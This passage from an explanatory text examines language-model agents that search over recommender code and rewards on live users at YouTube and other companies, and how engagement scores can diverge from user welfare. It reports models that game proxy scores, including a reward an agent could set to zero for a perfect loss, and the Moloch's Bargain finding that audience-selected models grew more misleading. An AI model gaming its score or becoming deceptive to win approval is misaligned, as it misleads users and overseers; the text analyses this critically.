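3. Run the program, its seed and the best simple method on recent cases of your own, with the same time limit for each.
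4. Change one property of the cases at a time, such as the number of items or the smallest size, and note where a simpler method starts to win.
5. Look at the worst case and at each kind of error separately, especially any that the score left out.
6. Describe what the program does in two or three sentences. Then delete the parts that make no difference, and see whether a short rule with a few adjustable numbers does as well.
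7. If the results come from a simulator, try the program on the real system at a small scale.
8. If someone claims that the program works for every input, ask for a proof, and have an expert compare the statement it proves with the claim.
9. Write down the range of inputs that you tested, and keep the old program ready to take over when something outside that range arrives.

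## Running the search on live users

Test cases can't fully measure the value of a change to a video app, because that value depends on how people use the app. Several companies now run program searches that base part of the score on users' behavior. YouTube uses language models to rewrite parts of its video recommendation system, and live tests to help decide which changes to keep.

### How a recommender ranks videos

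A video recommender first retrieves videos that might suit a user, and then a ranking model orders them. The ranking model is a neural network that learns from logs of earlier recommendations. For each recommendation, a formula called the *reward* turns what the user did into a number, and the model learns to predict that number for other videos. The app puts the videos with the highest predictions at the top.

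An engineer can change what a recommender optimises for by changing the reward, without editing the network. If the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, the model will favour videos that people click, including ones they abandon after five seconds. Rewarding the number of minutes watched instead will make it favour videos that people watch for longer.

### Why live scores are slow and noisy

Logs can't show how people would have responded to videos they were never offered, so companies use *A/B tests*. A company assigns users at random to two groups, gives one group the new version and the other the current one, and compares the averages.

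The two groups always differ a little by chance, and typical improvements are so small that this matters. Suppose each group has n people, whose individual viewing times have mean μ and standard deviation s. The 95% margin of error on the relative difference between the groups is about

1.96 · (s/μ) · √(2/n).

If s equals μ, a margin of 0.03% requires about 85 million people in each group. Halving the margin requires four times as many.

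Companies can reduce the noise by using what they already know about each person. *AgentX* (2026), a report from the Chinese video company Kuaishou on its search system, describes using CUPED, a method that predicts each person's activity from their behaviour before the test and subtracts the prediction. If earlier viewing explains half of the variation between people, about 43 million people per group would be enough in the example above.

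Live tests also take time, because a change in people's habits may take days or weeks to appear. The tests compete for users as well. In a three-week trial, AgentX rejected 268 ideas before launch, 64.7% of them because the setting they needed was already in use elsewhere, for example in another live experiment.

### YouTube's two loops

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe how Google runs its search on YouTube. They write the task as two nested optimisation problems:

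θ*(Φ) = argmin_θ L(D; θ, Φ)

Φ* = argmax_Φ M(θ*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C.

The first line is ordinary training. It finds the network weights θ that minimise the loss L, a measure of prediction error, on the logged data D. The set-up Φ, which stays fixed during training, includes the network's structure, the reward and the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights). The second line is the search for the set-up whose trained model gives the best result M on the *north-star metrics*, the online measures that the company treats as its final test. G stands for constraints such as training cost, and C for their limits.

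M can only be measured on live users, so the system measures it in a slow loop and tests ideas without it in a fast one. In the fast loop, an offline agent runs every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs or score the results. The agent uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and typically proposes changing about ten lines of a thousand-line model definition. It has separate prompts for the optimiser, the network's structure and the reward, because a single prompt covering the whole codebase led to hallucinations once it reached about 400,000 tokens.

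In the slow loop, an online agent runs once a day. It reads a shared *experiment journal*, which records every configuration with its offline score and any live results, and ranks the most promising ones. Newly chosen configurations go through full training and receive a share of live traffic, while those that have dropped out of the top group stop receiving traffic.

The online agent writes the live results into the journal, and the offline agent uses them to avoid directions that looked good on quick proxies but failed with users. Users' behaviour therefore affects what the proposer tries next, as well as which changes survive.

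### Similarities to AlphaEvolve and differences from it

The journal does the job of AlphaEvolve's program database. The two loops work like an evaluation cascade whose last stage is a live test.

AlphaEvolve's controller picks parents by rule, but on YouTube, a language model decides which candidates go live. The model's prompt lists the online metrics in order of importance and sets guardrails, such as a limit of +1% on one unnamed metric, so its wording can change which of two candidates ranks higher. If the model misreads the journal, a worse candidate may get the live traffic.

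The two systems also store history differently. The YouTube prompt contains about 100 earlier attempts, each recorded only as its difference from the production set-up. Wang and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve has to trim its history much more because whole program files are large. The YouTube system doesn't use islands to keep candidates varied. By default, the proposer tended to follow a learning rate of 0.1 with one of 0.11, so the prompt includes an instruction to balance "exploration, exploitation, and innovation".

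Wang and colleagues compared versions of the offline agent on the optimiser task, over six runs of 70 ideas each. They reported the loss in standard deviations from the average, where lower is better. The full version scored −0.84, clearly better than a version without any history (1.05) and one with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.85). They also call it critical to tell the model that it's an expert engineer, but the version without that instruction scored −0.52, and its interval overlaps almost entirely with the full version's.

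### The agent that rewrites the reward

The offline agent can grade a new optimiser by the model's loss, because the model still has to predict the same numbers. This doesn't work for a new reward. If the agent set the reward to zero for every video, a model could predict it perfectly and get a loss of zero.

Less extreme edits cause the same problem. In *Try Before You Evolve* (Huang, Feng and Wu, 2026), language models rewrote the training code of a recommender for office products. After a short training run, an edit that changed the loss formula had a loss of 6.2, while two edits that kept the old formula had losses of about 1.05. Of the three, only the edit with a loss of 6.2 ranked products better than the program they all started from.

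The YouTube agent therefore grades rewards with a separate measure. After training a model on a new reward, it calculates how well the model's predictions correlate with *long watches*, which are views that last longer than a set time. YouTube's other measures include correlations with repeat viewing and with users returning to the service. These measures don't depend on the reward's formula, so the agent can use them to compare rewards.

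This limits how far the agent sets its own goal. It can write any formula, but the formula's offline score depends on how well it helps the model identify long watches, and people decided that long watches should count.

The agent queries logs of user behaviour to find ideas. Wang and colleagues give the example of a hypothesis that shared videos lead to more watch time, which the agent supports by comparing the average watch times of shared and unshared videos. This is weak evidence for putting shares into the reward. People may both share and finish a video because they like it, in which case favouring shared videos might not increase watch time. The live test can catch this mistake if the north-star metrics include watch time.

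The reward that reached production added one factor to the human-written version. The old reward had the form (A + B) × C, and the new one is F × (A + B) × C. The published code for F omits the names of its signals, but its structure is

F = max(a, 1 − max(0, x)/b).

Here x is a logged quantity, treated as zero if missing. If b is positive and a lies between 0 and 1, F starts at 1 and falls as x rises until it reaches the floor a. Wang and colleagues describe the new signal only as showing whether the user is "actively engaging with content on the site".

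Suppose, for illustration, that x is the number of minutes since a viewer last touched the screen, with a = 0.2 and b = 60. The factor is 1 just after a touch, 0.5 after 30 minutes, and 0.2 from 48 minutes on. At that point, a video playing to someone who has fallen asleep counts for a fifth of its former value, which seems an improvement. But a long documentary that someone watches attentively without touching the screen is discounted just as much, which seems less fair. The published details are too sparse to show whether the real factor has a similar weakness.

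In its live test, the new reward raised the YouTube-level metric by 0.05% (95% interval 0.02% to 0.08%) and the surface-level metric by 0.17% (interval 0.13% to 0.22%). A *surface* is a part of the service with its own recommendations, in this case the page where a video plays. If the YouTube-level metric were viewing time, a 0.05% gain would be about two seconds per hour.

### The other results on YouTube

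The table shows all nine results that Wang and colleagues report, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last two come from a different surface.

| Change | YouTube-level metric | Surface-level metric |
|---|---|---|
| New optimiser (RMSprop) | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Training made 4 times faster | −0.01% (−0.05 to 0.03) | +0.06% (−0.02 to 0.13) |
| Training made a further 2 times faster | +0.01% (−0.03 to 0.05) | +0.09% (0.04 to 0.15) |
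| Gates added to the network | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Gates refined | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New factor in the reward | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| New numerical settings in the reward | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |
| Second surface: new optimiser (FTRL) | +0.03% (0.01 to 0.05) | +0.16% (0.06 to 0.26) |
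| Second surface: Wide & Deep network | +0.08% (0.04 to 0.13) | +1.10% (0.98 to 1.22) |

Three of the nine changes had no clear effect on the YouTube-level metric. Two of them made training faster, and for those this was a good result, because the aim was to save computing without doing harm. The result for the third, the refined gates, is harder to interpret. They raised the surface-level metric with no clear change across YouTube, perhaps because people used the video page more and other parts of the site less, or because the effect on the whole site was too small to detect.

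The online agent searched for the new numerical settings by testing on live users, with no offline score. It found values for four settings in two weeks, whereas engineers had tried for several months without improving both metrics at once.

The intervals don't account for how many other changes the system tested and dropped. If the new reward factor had no effect on the YouTube-level metric, a gain of at least 0.05% would occur about once in 2,000 tests, so the chance of at least one such result in 100 tests would be about 5%. Wang and colleagues don't report how many live tests they ran to get the results in the table. Luck can't plausibly explain the surface-level gain, which is more than seven standard errors above zero.

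Wang and colleagues report that the agents' improvements were, on average, larger than those from 64% of the previous six months' manual launches on the YouTube-level metric and 73% on the surface-level metric.

The paper doesn't name either north-star metric. Wang and colleagues describe the ultimate goal as long-term user satisfaction, and they list survey responses among the roughly 100 signals and combinations that a reward could use. The metrics may therefore include surveys, but they may also consist entirely of *engagement*, the record of users' clicks, viewing and visits. More engagement doesn't always leave users better off, and the paper reports no separate measure of their satisfaction or welfare, so its results can't show whether they benefited.

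### What the search costs and what people still do

The agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week. The team ran about one to ten a week by hand, and each took an engineer about one to ten hours a week. Calls to the language models cost about $20,000 over six months, which is less than $8 per experiment if the agents ran 100 a week throughout.

This figure excludes training the models, which is the larger expense. Each model takes as much computing to train as one designed by an engineer, so running ten times as many experiments requires roughly ten times as much computing for training, unless the models are changed to need less. The agents did make one model eight times faster.

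Wang and colleagues put the engineers' time at zero hours per experiment, but engineers still present the first research idea to the offline agent and review the live results at the end. They don't have to approve a candidate before it reaches live users. People also chose the metrics, their order of importance and the limits, which shape every later experiment.

### Other ways to use live tests

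*EvoRec* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba that ran without live users. Four language-model agents edited a product recommender for up to 50 rounds, with offline ranking accuracy as the score. The final recommender then ran in a seven-day A/B test on the advertising platform of a Southeast Asian shopping service, with 20% of users in each group. It raised advertising revenue by 1.85% and click-through (the share of displayed items that people click) by 1.02%, both statistically significant.

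The live test is much stronger evidence than the offline results. In Mu and colleagues' industrial data, recall (here, the share of users whose next item appears near the top of the list) is lower for the top ten than for the top five. This is impossible when each user has one hidden item, so at least some of the numbers or labels must be wrong. The live test also played no part in choosing the edits, so its result is less likely to reflect a lucky one. In *RecHarness*, Ling, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly ran a seven-day test of a model that Kuaishou's search had selected offline, and found 0.534% more advertising revenue.

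In *AutoLR*, Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026) describe a setup at the Chinese games company NetEase that relies more on engineers, who choose which models go to live tests. Nine of these led to documented gains. Zhang and colleagues also warn of a "KEEP ratchet" in the offline part of the search. As in Hu and Tang's loops, a candidate that wins by luck becomes the baseline for later experiments, so the record can show steady progress that nobody can reproduce.

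*CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that adjusts a recommender on Meta's live service. The model changes the settings every three days, observing the effect before each new change. In one use, it divides a fixed budget among the sources that supply videos. The paper reports higher engagement at no extra serving cost on one platform and lower costs without a loss of engagement on another. With three-day cycles, the system can try no more than about 120 configurations a year. It also keeps a record of only the last three cycles, so it may repeat a change that failed a month earlier.

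*SR-Agent* (2026) describes a more cautious design for online shops. Its agent can edit only a limited set of rules that apply after the ranking model runs. This gives up some possible improvements, but people can audit and test the changes quickly.

### AgentX and the rewards that live tests choose

Kuaishou's AgentX uses A/B test results as the authoritative score. Its agents propose ideas, write the code, run the tests and record the lessons. In a three-week trial, they produced 374 ideas, of which 106 passed review, 100 went live and ten qualified for full release. Eight of the ten were for the main video feed and together raised the time users spent in the app by 0.561%.

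Some of these successes may be luck. If none of the 100 changes had any effect, tests at the usual 5% significance level would still show two or three significant improvements. AgentX also requires a minimum gain and checks for harm elsewhere, but the measured gains of the changes that pass will still tend to be too high, and adding up eight of them also adds up their errors.

A separate study shows how much live tests can add to offline ones. AgentX combined ideas from published papers into new ranking models, and 104 of them beat a simplified version of Kuaishou's own model on public data. It sent 22 to live tests, where five did better than the current system and two qualified for release.

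In one AgentX example, a reward passed a live test while a known worry about it remained unresolved. The system proposed boosting videos that people share, save or replay, which the AgentX report calls post-consumption value, or P. The first version multiplied a video's existing score by 1 + βP, where β is a fixed weight. Watch time rose by only 0.021%, which was not statistically reliable. The evaluation agent suggested that the formula might be boosting low-quality viral or bait-like videos as well as good ones.

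The second version replaced P with max(P − τ, 0), where τ is a threshold, which the report calls a quality gate. Watch time rose by 0.071%, and the measures of user experience stayed stable. But the gate removes the boost from videos with low post-consumption value, so it doesn't stop bait that people share and replay. If τ is 0.3, for example, a thoughtful video with P = 0.2 loses its small boost, while a bait video with P = 0.8 keeps a boost of 0.5.

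The second version also used a different base score, aimed at viewing time, and a weight that varied with the user's activity. Those changes alone could explain the improvement, but *AgentX* still records a lesson for later searches that filtering by quality makes the signal more reliable. Testing the gate by itself, with human ratings of the videos it promoted, would show whether that is true.

### Engineering refinements and new ideas

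The language models in these systems may do little more than tune what engineers have already built. Tian, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AutoRSE* on six recommendation tasks, without live users. They gave coding agents a working recommender, one GPU and 12 hours to improve it, then scored the result on hidden data. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the average improvement was 16.1%.

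A language model then sorted the agents' 4,425 experiments by type. It classed 91.7% as engineering, which covers combining several models (59.0%), tuning numerical settings (26.2%) and changing the training procedure (6.6%). The other 8.3% involved new features, network structures or training objectives.

Tian and colleagues conclude that engineering also produced most of the gains, but these percentages only count attempts. An agent can test dozens of ways to weight a combination of models in the time it takes to train one new network, yet the new network may contribute more. In their case study, the best tuning and training changes improved one recommender's validation score by 3.4%, while a new way of using product information improved it by 6.6%.

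They also gave one agent a library of ideas from research papers and winning competition entries. Its scores rose by an average of 14.23% over its ordinary runs, while asking it to brainstorm more ideas helped little. This suggests the agent could carry out better ideas than it usually came up with. Since the library contained methods that had already worked elsewhere, it resembled the hint that helped AlphaEvolve with Nikodym sets.

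Five of YouTube's nine results are engineering by Tian and colleagues' categories, and the other four are changes to the network or the reward. The largest gain, 1.10% on the second surface, came from Wide & Deep, a design that Google researchers published in 2016. A search can therefore be valuable to a company without producing new methods, because a large service has many parts that nobody has had time to update.

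### Using clicks or visits as the score

A news site could use the same loop to evolve a program that writes headlines, with clicks as the score. Clicks arrive within hours, and a better headline can change them by far more than 0.05%. If 2% of readers click an ordinary headline, an A/B test needs about 80,000 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2.2%. A site with a million weekly readers could compare about 12 versions a week, so testing 1,000 candidates would take more than a year and a half.

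Luck would also inflate the winner's measured click rate. If all 12 versions had a true rate of 2%, the winner's measured rate would be about 2.08%. The site should therefore test the winner again with new readers before making it a parent.

Return visits are harder to use, because a person's decision to come back may take days and depends on everything they saw on the site. The site would have to keep each group of readers on one version of the program for weeks and count how often they returned. Each person would then count as one data point, even if they saw hundreds of headlines.

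A smaller site would probably need a substitute score, such as a model trained on old headlines to predict clicks. The model could score thousands of candidates in a few minutes, but the search would favour headlines it overrates, which are likely to include kinds the site has never published. After each round, the site could show the top few headlines to real readers and add the results to the model's training data, which would correct some of these errors before the next round.

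## What engagement and traffic scores reward

A search that scores headlines by clicks will find headlines that people click. That helps readers only if a click is a good sign that they wanted what they got. Every common measure of activity can also rise for other reasons, which differ by measure.

### What each measure can pick up

| Measure | What the log records | What can raise it without helping the user |
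|---|---|---|
| Visits and page views | Someone or something requested a page | Automated visitors, pages that reload themselves, one article spread over ten pages |
| Clicks | A person opened an item | A misleading headline or picture |
| Watch time | A video played | Autoplay, padding, compulsion, a viewer who has fallen asleep |
| Reactions, comments and shares | A person responded | Provocation, since people also respond in order to argue or condemn |
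| Return visits | A person came back | Habit, notifications, cliffhangers, a lack of alternatives |

Traffic is the weakest of these measures, because a page request doesn't show that a person visited. Traffic also depends on other companies' decisions. After Facebook changed its feed in early 2018, BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% and Breitbart's by 46% compared with the previous six months, according to Hagey and Horwitz's 2021 Wall Street Journal report, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. A publisher that judged new code by comparing one month's traffic with the last would have rejected good changes during that period. An A/B test removes this error but still counts automated visits.

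People click before they have seen the item, so a click score can reward only what the item appears to offer. Watch time and comments come while people are using it. Return visits come afterwards, so they are probably the best of these measures for judging whether people valued what they got, though they are also the slowest and noisiest.

### The case for engagement

Engagement data is much more plentiful than survey data. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-month experiment with 9,386 social media users that recorded 84 million actions, such as likes and shares. The three main surveys produced about 26,000 responses, or one for every 3,200 actions. The actions are therefore much easier to use in a program search that has to compare thousands of candidates.

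Engagement data is also hard to dismiss. A team that loves its new design can reword a survey or play down a few complaints, but it can't easily explain away a drop in use. A shared metric also lets a large company coordinate. Fortune (2019) reports that YouTube uses its main metrics to guide most business and technical decisions, including how it pays staff.

The most principled argument for engagement scores is that they reflect what people choose. Watching a video takes time, while a survey answer takes almost no effort and may describe the person someone would like to be. Someone who says they want documentaries and watches football may prefer football, and a company that overrides this choice is imposing its own taste. YouTube's 2012 post *Why We Focus on Watch Time* makes a version of this argument, treating more watching as a sign that viewers are happier. A Facebook employee gave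 the commercial version in an internal training video that Hagey and Horwitz quote, saying that people will probably leave an app that is bad for them.

This argument is good when people choose deliberately, but weaker when they act on impulse and would have chosen differently with a moment's thought.

### When impulse and judgement disagree

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform that aims only to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. Each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. The considered side decides whether to visit the platform, and in the model, this side's preferences count as what the user really wants. But if an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user automatically goes on to the next one.

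After each item, the considered side still wants more with probability q, so it enjoys 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each is worth v, but uses time that would have been worth W elsewhere. Once the considered side has had enough, the impulsive side continues with probability p after each item. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and is worth nothing. The averages for a whole visit are

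length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away. Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1:

| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to stop | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

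Two of the changes lengthen the average visit from 10 items to 14. One makes the user better off and the other takes away most of the benefit, but both get the same result in a test that measures visit length. If the platform can only make its feed harder to stop, visits peak at 15 items when p = 5/6, where the net benefit is zero. The platform would see engagement rise steadily up to that point and then vanish as the user quits altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey".

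Impulsive appeal isn't always bad, because content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 increase in p. The user is then best off at p = 0.5, with a net benefit of 6 from 11 items. But the longest visits come at about p = 0.9, where the user views nearly 19 items and again gains nothing. A search that raised engagement from a low starting point would help the user at first and harm them later, while the score kept rising.

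The model doesn't show how often this happens on real services. It also gives no weight to anything the impulsive side enjoys, which a defender of engagement could fairly dispute. It assumes users know their average net benefit and leave as soon as it turns negative, but real people may take much longer to notice.

Return visits depend on the considered side here, but only on whether the net benefit is above zero, so users who gain 7 and users who gain 1 both come back. In a varied population, some people would reach zero sooner than others, so a falling return rate could give an earlier warning than it does for a single user.

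### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for this kind of gap on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter's algorithm at the time predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each user followed.

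Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They said what emotions each tweet expressed, what emotions it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side. The table gives the algorithm's effect relative to the chronological timeline, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
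|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, and these tweets made them happier as well as angrier. For politics, however, the algorithm chose angrier tweets that people wanted less. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so for political tweets, the time people spent conflicted with what they said they wanted.

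A difference of 0.18 standard deviations is small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a political tweet from the algorithm would be rated higher than one from the chronological timeline about 45% of the time. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in a national survey, and rating twenty tweets one by one isn't much like scrolling. The chronological timeline contained only tweets from accounts people followed, so some of the difference may come from adding strangers' tweets rather than from ranking by engagement.

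Milli and colleagues also built each person a timeline of the tweets they said they wanted most. It contained less anger but was no less hostile to the reader's political opponents, so asking people what they want doesn't automatically solve the problem either.

### Whether feeds change their users

The audit measured reactions to single tweets. Feed experiments test whether seeing a different feed for weeks changes people's attitudes. They usually measure *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

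In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of their usual ones during the 2020 US election. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their polarisation didn't detectably change.

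This is good evidence that changing one person's feed for a few months has little effect on how they feel about the other party. It is weaker evidence about how engagement ranking affects a society, because the people whose feeds changed still saw posts by publishers and politicians who were writing for everyone else's engagement-ranked feeds.

Effects may also outlast the algorithm that caused them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made political opinions more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Of those who switched, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with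 8.0% of those who kept the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably in part because people kept following the accounts it had introduced. Finding no effect from switching an algorithm off therefore doesn't show that switching it on had none. But Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation in either direction, which agrees with the result from Facebook and Instagram.

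Changing particular kinds of content has had more effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used language models to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 people over ten days. The feeds showed either more or fewer posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. Seeing more of these posts immediately increased sadness and anger. According to Stray and colleagues, the experiment moved the gap in warmth between the parties by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

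Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 US election. The rankings promoted content such as constructive posts, news from credible sources, and posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. On average, they narrowed the gap in warmth by about 1.5 degrees, while the long-term trend has been for it to widen by about 0.6 degrees a year. They had no detectable effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

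The fall in polarisation was statistically significant at the 5% level, but it was one of ten main outcomes. If none of the ten had changed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The fall is probably real, though small, because Piccardi and colleagues found a similar effect and four of the five rankings were designed to reduce polarisation.

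A company choosing a score may care more about the effect on use. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. So a feed can become less divisive without losing engagement, at least on some services.

### Two companies that changed their proxy

YouTube's recommendations originally favoured videos that attracted clicks. In a 2012 post, YouTube admitted that this rewarded suggestive thumbnails and videos that people clicked and then abandoned. It replaced clicks with the time a recommendation would add to a person's whole viewing session. VideoNuze, an online video news site, reported the switch on March 15, 2012. Views fell sharply, but just as many people visited the site and watch time rose. By May, the average watch time had reached four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier.

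That average overstates the improvement if it refers to time per view. Suppose six of every ten views last ten seconds and the other four last four minutes, for an average of 1.7 minutes. If the six short views disappear, the average rises to four minutes even though nobody watches anything for longer. But YouTube also reported an immediate rise in total viewing time, which losing short views would not cause.

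The change was an improvement, since a video with a misleading thumbnail gets little credit for a viewer who leaves after ten seconds. It did not address videos that hold people's attention with false or extreme claims. Fortune reports that by 2019 YouTube was working on another metric, "quality watch time," but had not decided how it would work.

In January 2018, Facebook adopted a different kind of score, *meaningful social interactions*. It gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a share without text, and 30 for a significant comment or message. Multipliers then adjusted these points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited research that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than contact with others, and said he expected time on the site to fall. The company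 was also worried because comments, likes and shares had declined throughout 2017.

Without the multipliers, a holiday photo with 200 likes and two significant comments would score 260 points. An article with 10 likes and an argument of 20 significant comments would score 610. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that this kind of post was doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking the post or arguing about race.

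The change largely worked by Facebook's own measures. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to one internal memo, people got more meaning from posts by close contacts. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said that their feeds had got worse. Facebook's researchers later reported that one Polish party had moved from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the party blamed the algorithm.

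Hagey and Horwitz based much of their account on internal memos, which are good evidence of what Facebook's staff believed but weaker evidence of cause. The Polish figure is the party's own estimate, and BuzzFeed had a commercial reason to complain. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. Still, the weights make the mechanism plausible. It looks like a causal Goodhart failure, in which comments among friends may correlate with well-being but producing more of them doesn't increase it.

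A company that judges every repair by the old metric will tend to reject the repairs that matter most, and Facebook ran into this problem when it tried to fix its score. Its data scientists found that false content spread less when the algorithm stopped boosting posts it predicted people would reshare in long chains. The company made this change for civic and health content in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to an internal memo, would not launch the change if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions.

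### Language models that compete for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) is closer to program search because it used an audience's choices to select what language models wrote. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. A model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 people simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to produce messages like the winners. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

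The table shows the results of the second method on products, candidates and news articles that the models hadn't seen in training. A larger OpenAI model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading before training | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
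| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The clearest case is Qwen on social media, where the number of posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 in 1,024 after training. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died. On the same task, Llama won more contests after training but produced less disinformation. It also wrote three or four more misleading sales pitches, a difference within the variation between repeated checks.

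The paper's abstract combines results from different models, which makes the trade-off look tidier than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these numbers come from Llama models trained with different methods. The model that gained 6.3 points in sales had only 5.7% more misrepresentation. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

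El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and similar facts instead of a biography. The trained models still won more contests, and misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and social media disinformation fell in three of four cases.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness wasn't limited to the simulation. But the simulated audience saw only the competing messages, with no product description or news article to check them against. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know the facts and punish fabrication. Their results support the conclusion that selection by an audience that can't check facts sometimes makes a model less truthful, even when the prompt tells it to stay truthful.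 Similarly, a request for readable code has no effect if the scorer doesn't measure readability.

### From these cases to automated search

None of these studies had a language model evolve programs for clicks or watch time. People designed the feeds, and El and Zou trained a model's weights instead of selecting code. The claim that program search will have the same problem is therefore an inference. Engagement can rise in ways that don't help users, and both engineers' changes and model training have produced such increases unintentionally. A program search that edits a ranking formula can change the same weights that Facebook's engineers changed. It would probably find the same shortcuts at least sometimes, but the evidence doesn't show how often or how much harm would result.

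YouTube's and Kuaishou's reports on their live searches contain little about whether users were better off. The theorem about omitted attributes doesn't settle this either, because it concerns a score optimized to its limit, while these systems gain a fraction of a percent at a time.

Changes that each slightly raise a score can add up to a harm that nobody notices. Suppose a company can measure watch time to within 0.03%, and 1% of its users answer a satisfaction survey. If answers vary about as much between people as viewing does, the survey's margin of error will be ten times as large, or 0.3%. A change that raises watch time by 0.05% and lowers satisfaction by 0.05% will look like a clear success with no side effects. Fifty such changes would lower satisfaction by about 2.5%. Engineers working by hand could make the same mistake, but an automated search can accumulate these changes much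 sooner. The company could detect the total effect by comparing a version with all fifty changes to the old version.

Stray and colleagues cite evidence that users take about three months to respond fully to a change in a platform. A search that judges a candidate after a week will record the increase in viewing but may miss users who later tire of the service. By the time they do, the search will have built many more candidates on the winning one.

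Strange code makes the cause of a gain harder to recognise. An engineer who wants to promote arguments has to propose it to colleagues, who may object. A language model can get the same effect by proposing a factor that combines three logged signals, perhaps without anyone realising that the factor is highest for posts that start fights. People can still read and delete a line of code more easily than they can find the same preference inside a neural network. But reading the code isn't enough to predict its effects. Facebook's point system was short and clear, and the company still didn't foresee what it would reward.

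A search that can rewrite its reward might find that angry comments predict future visits and give them more weight. It might equally find that people who watch passively for hours tend to leave, and give that kind of viewing less weight. The north-star metric determines which of these changes the search keeps, so the freedom to rewrite the reward increases both the benefit of a good metric and the harm from a bad one.

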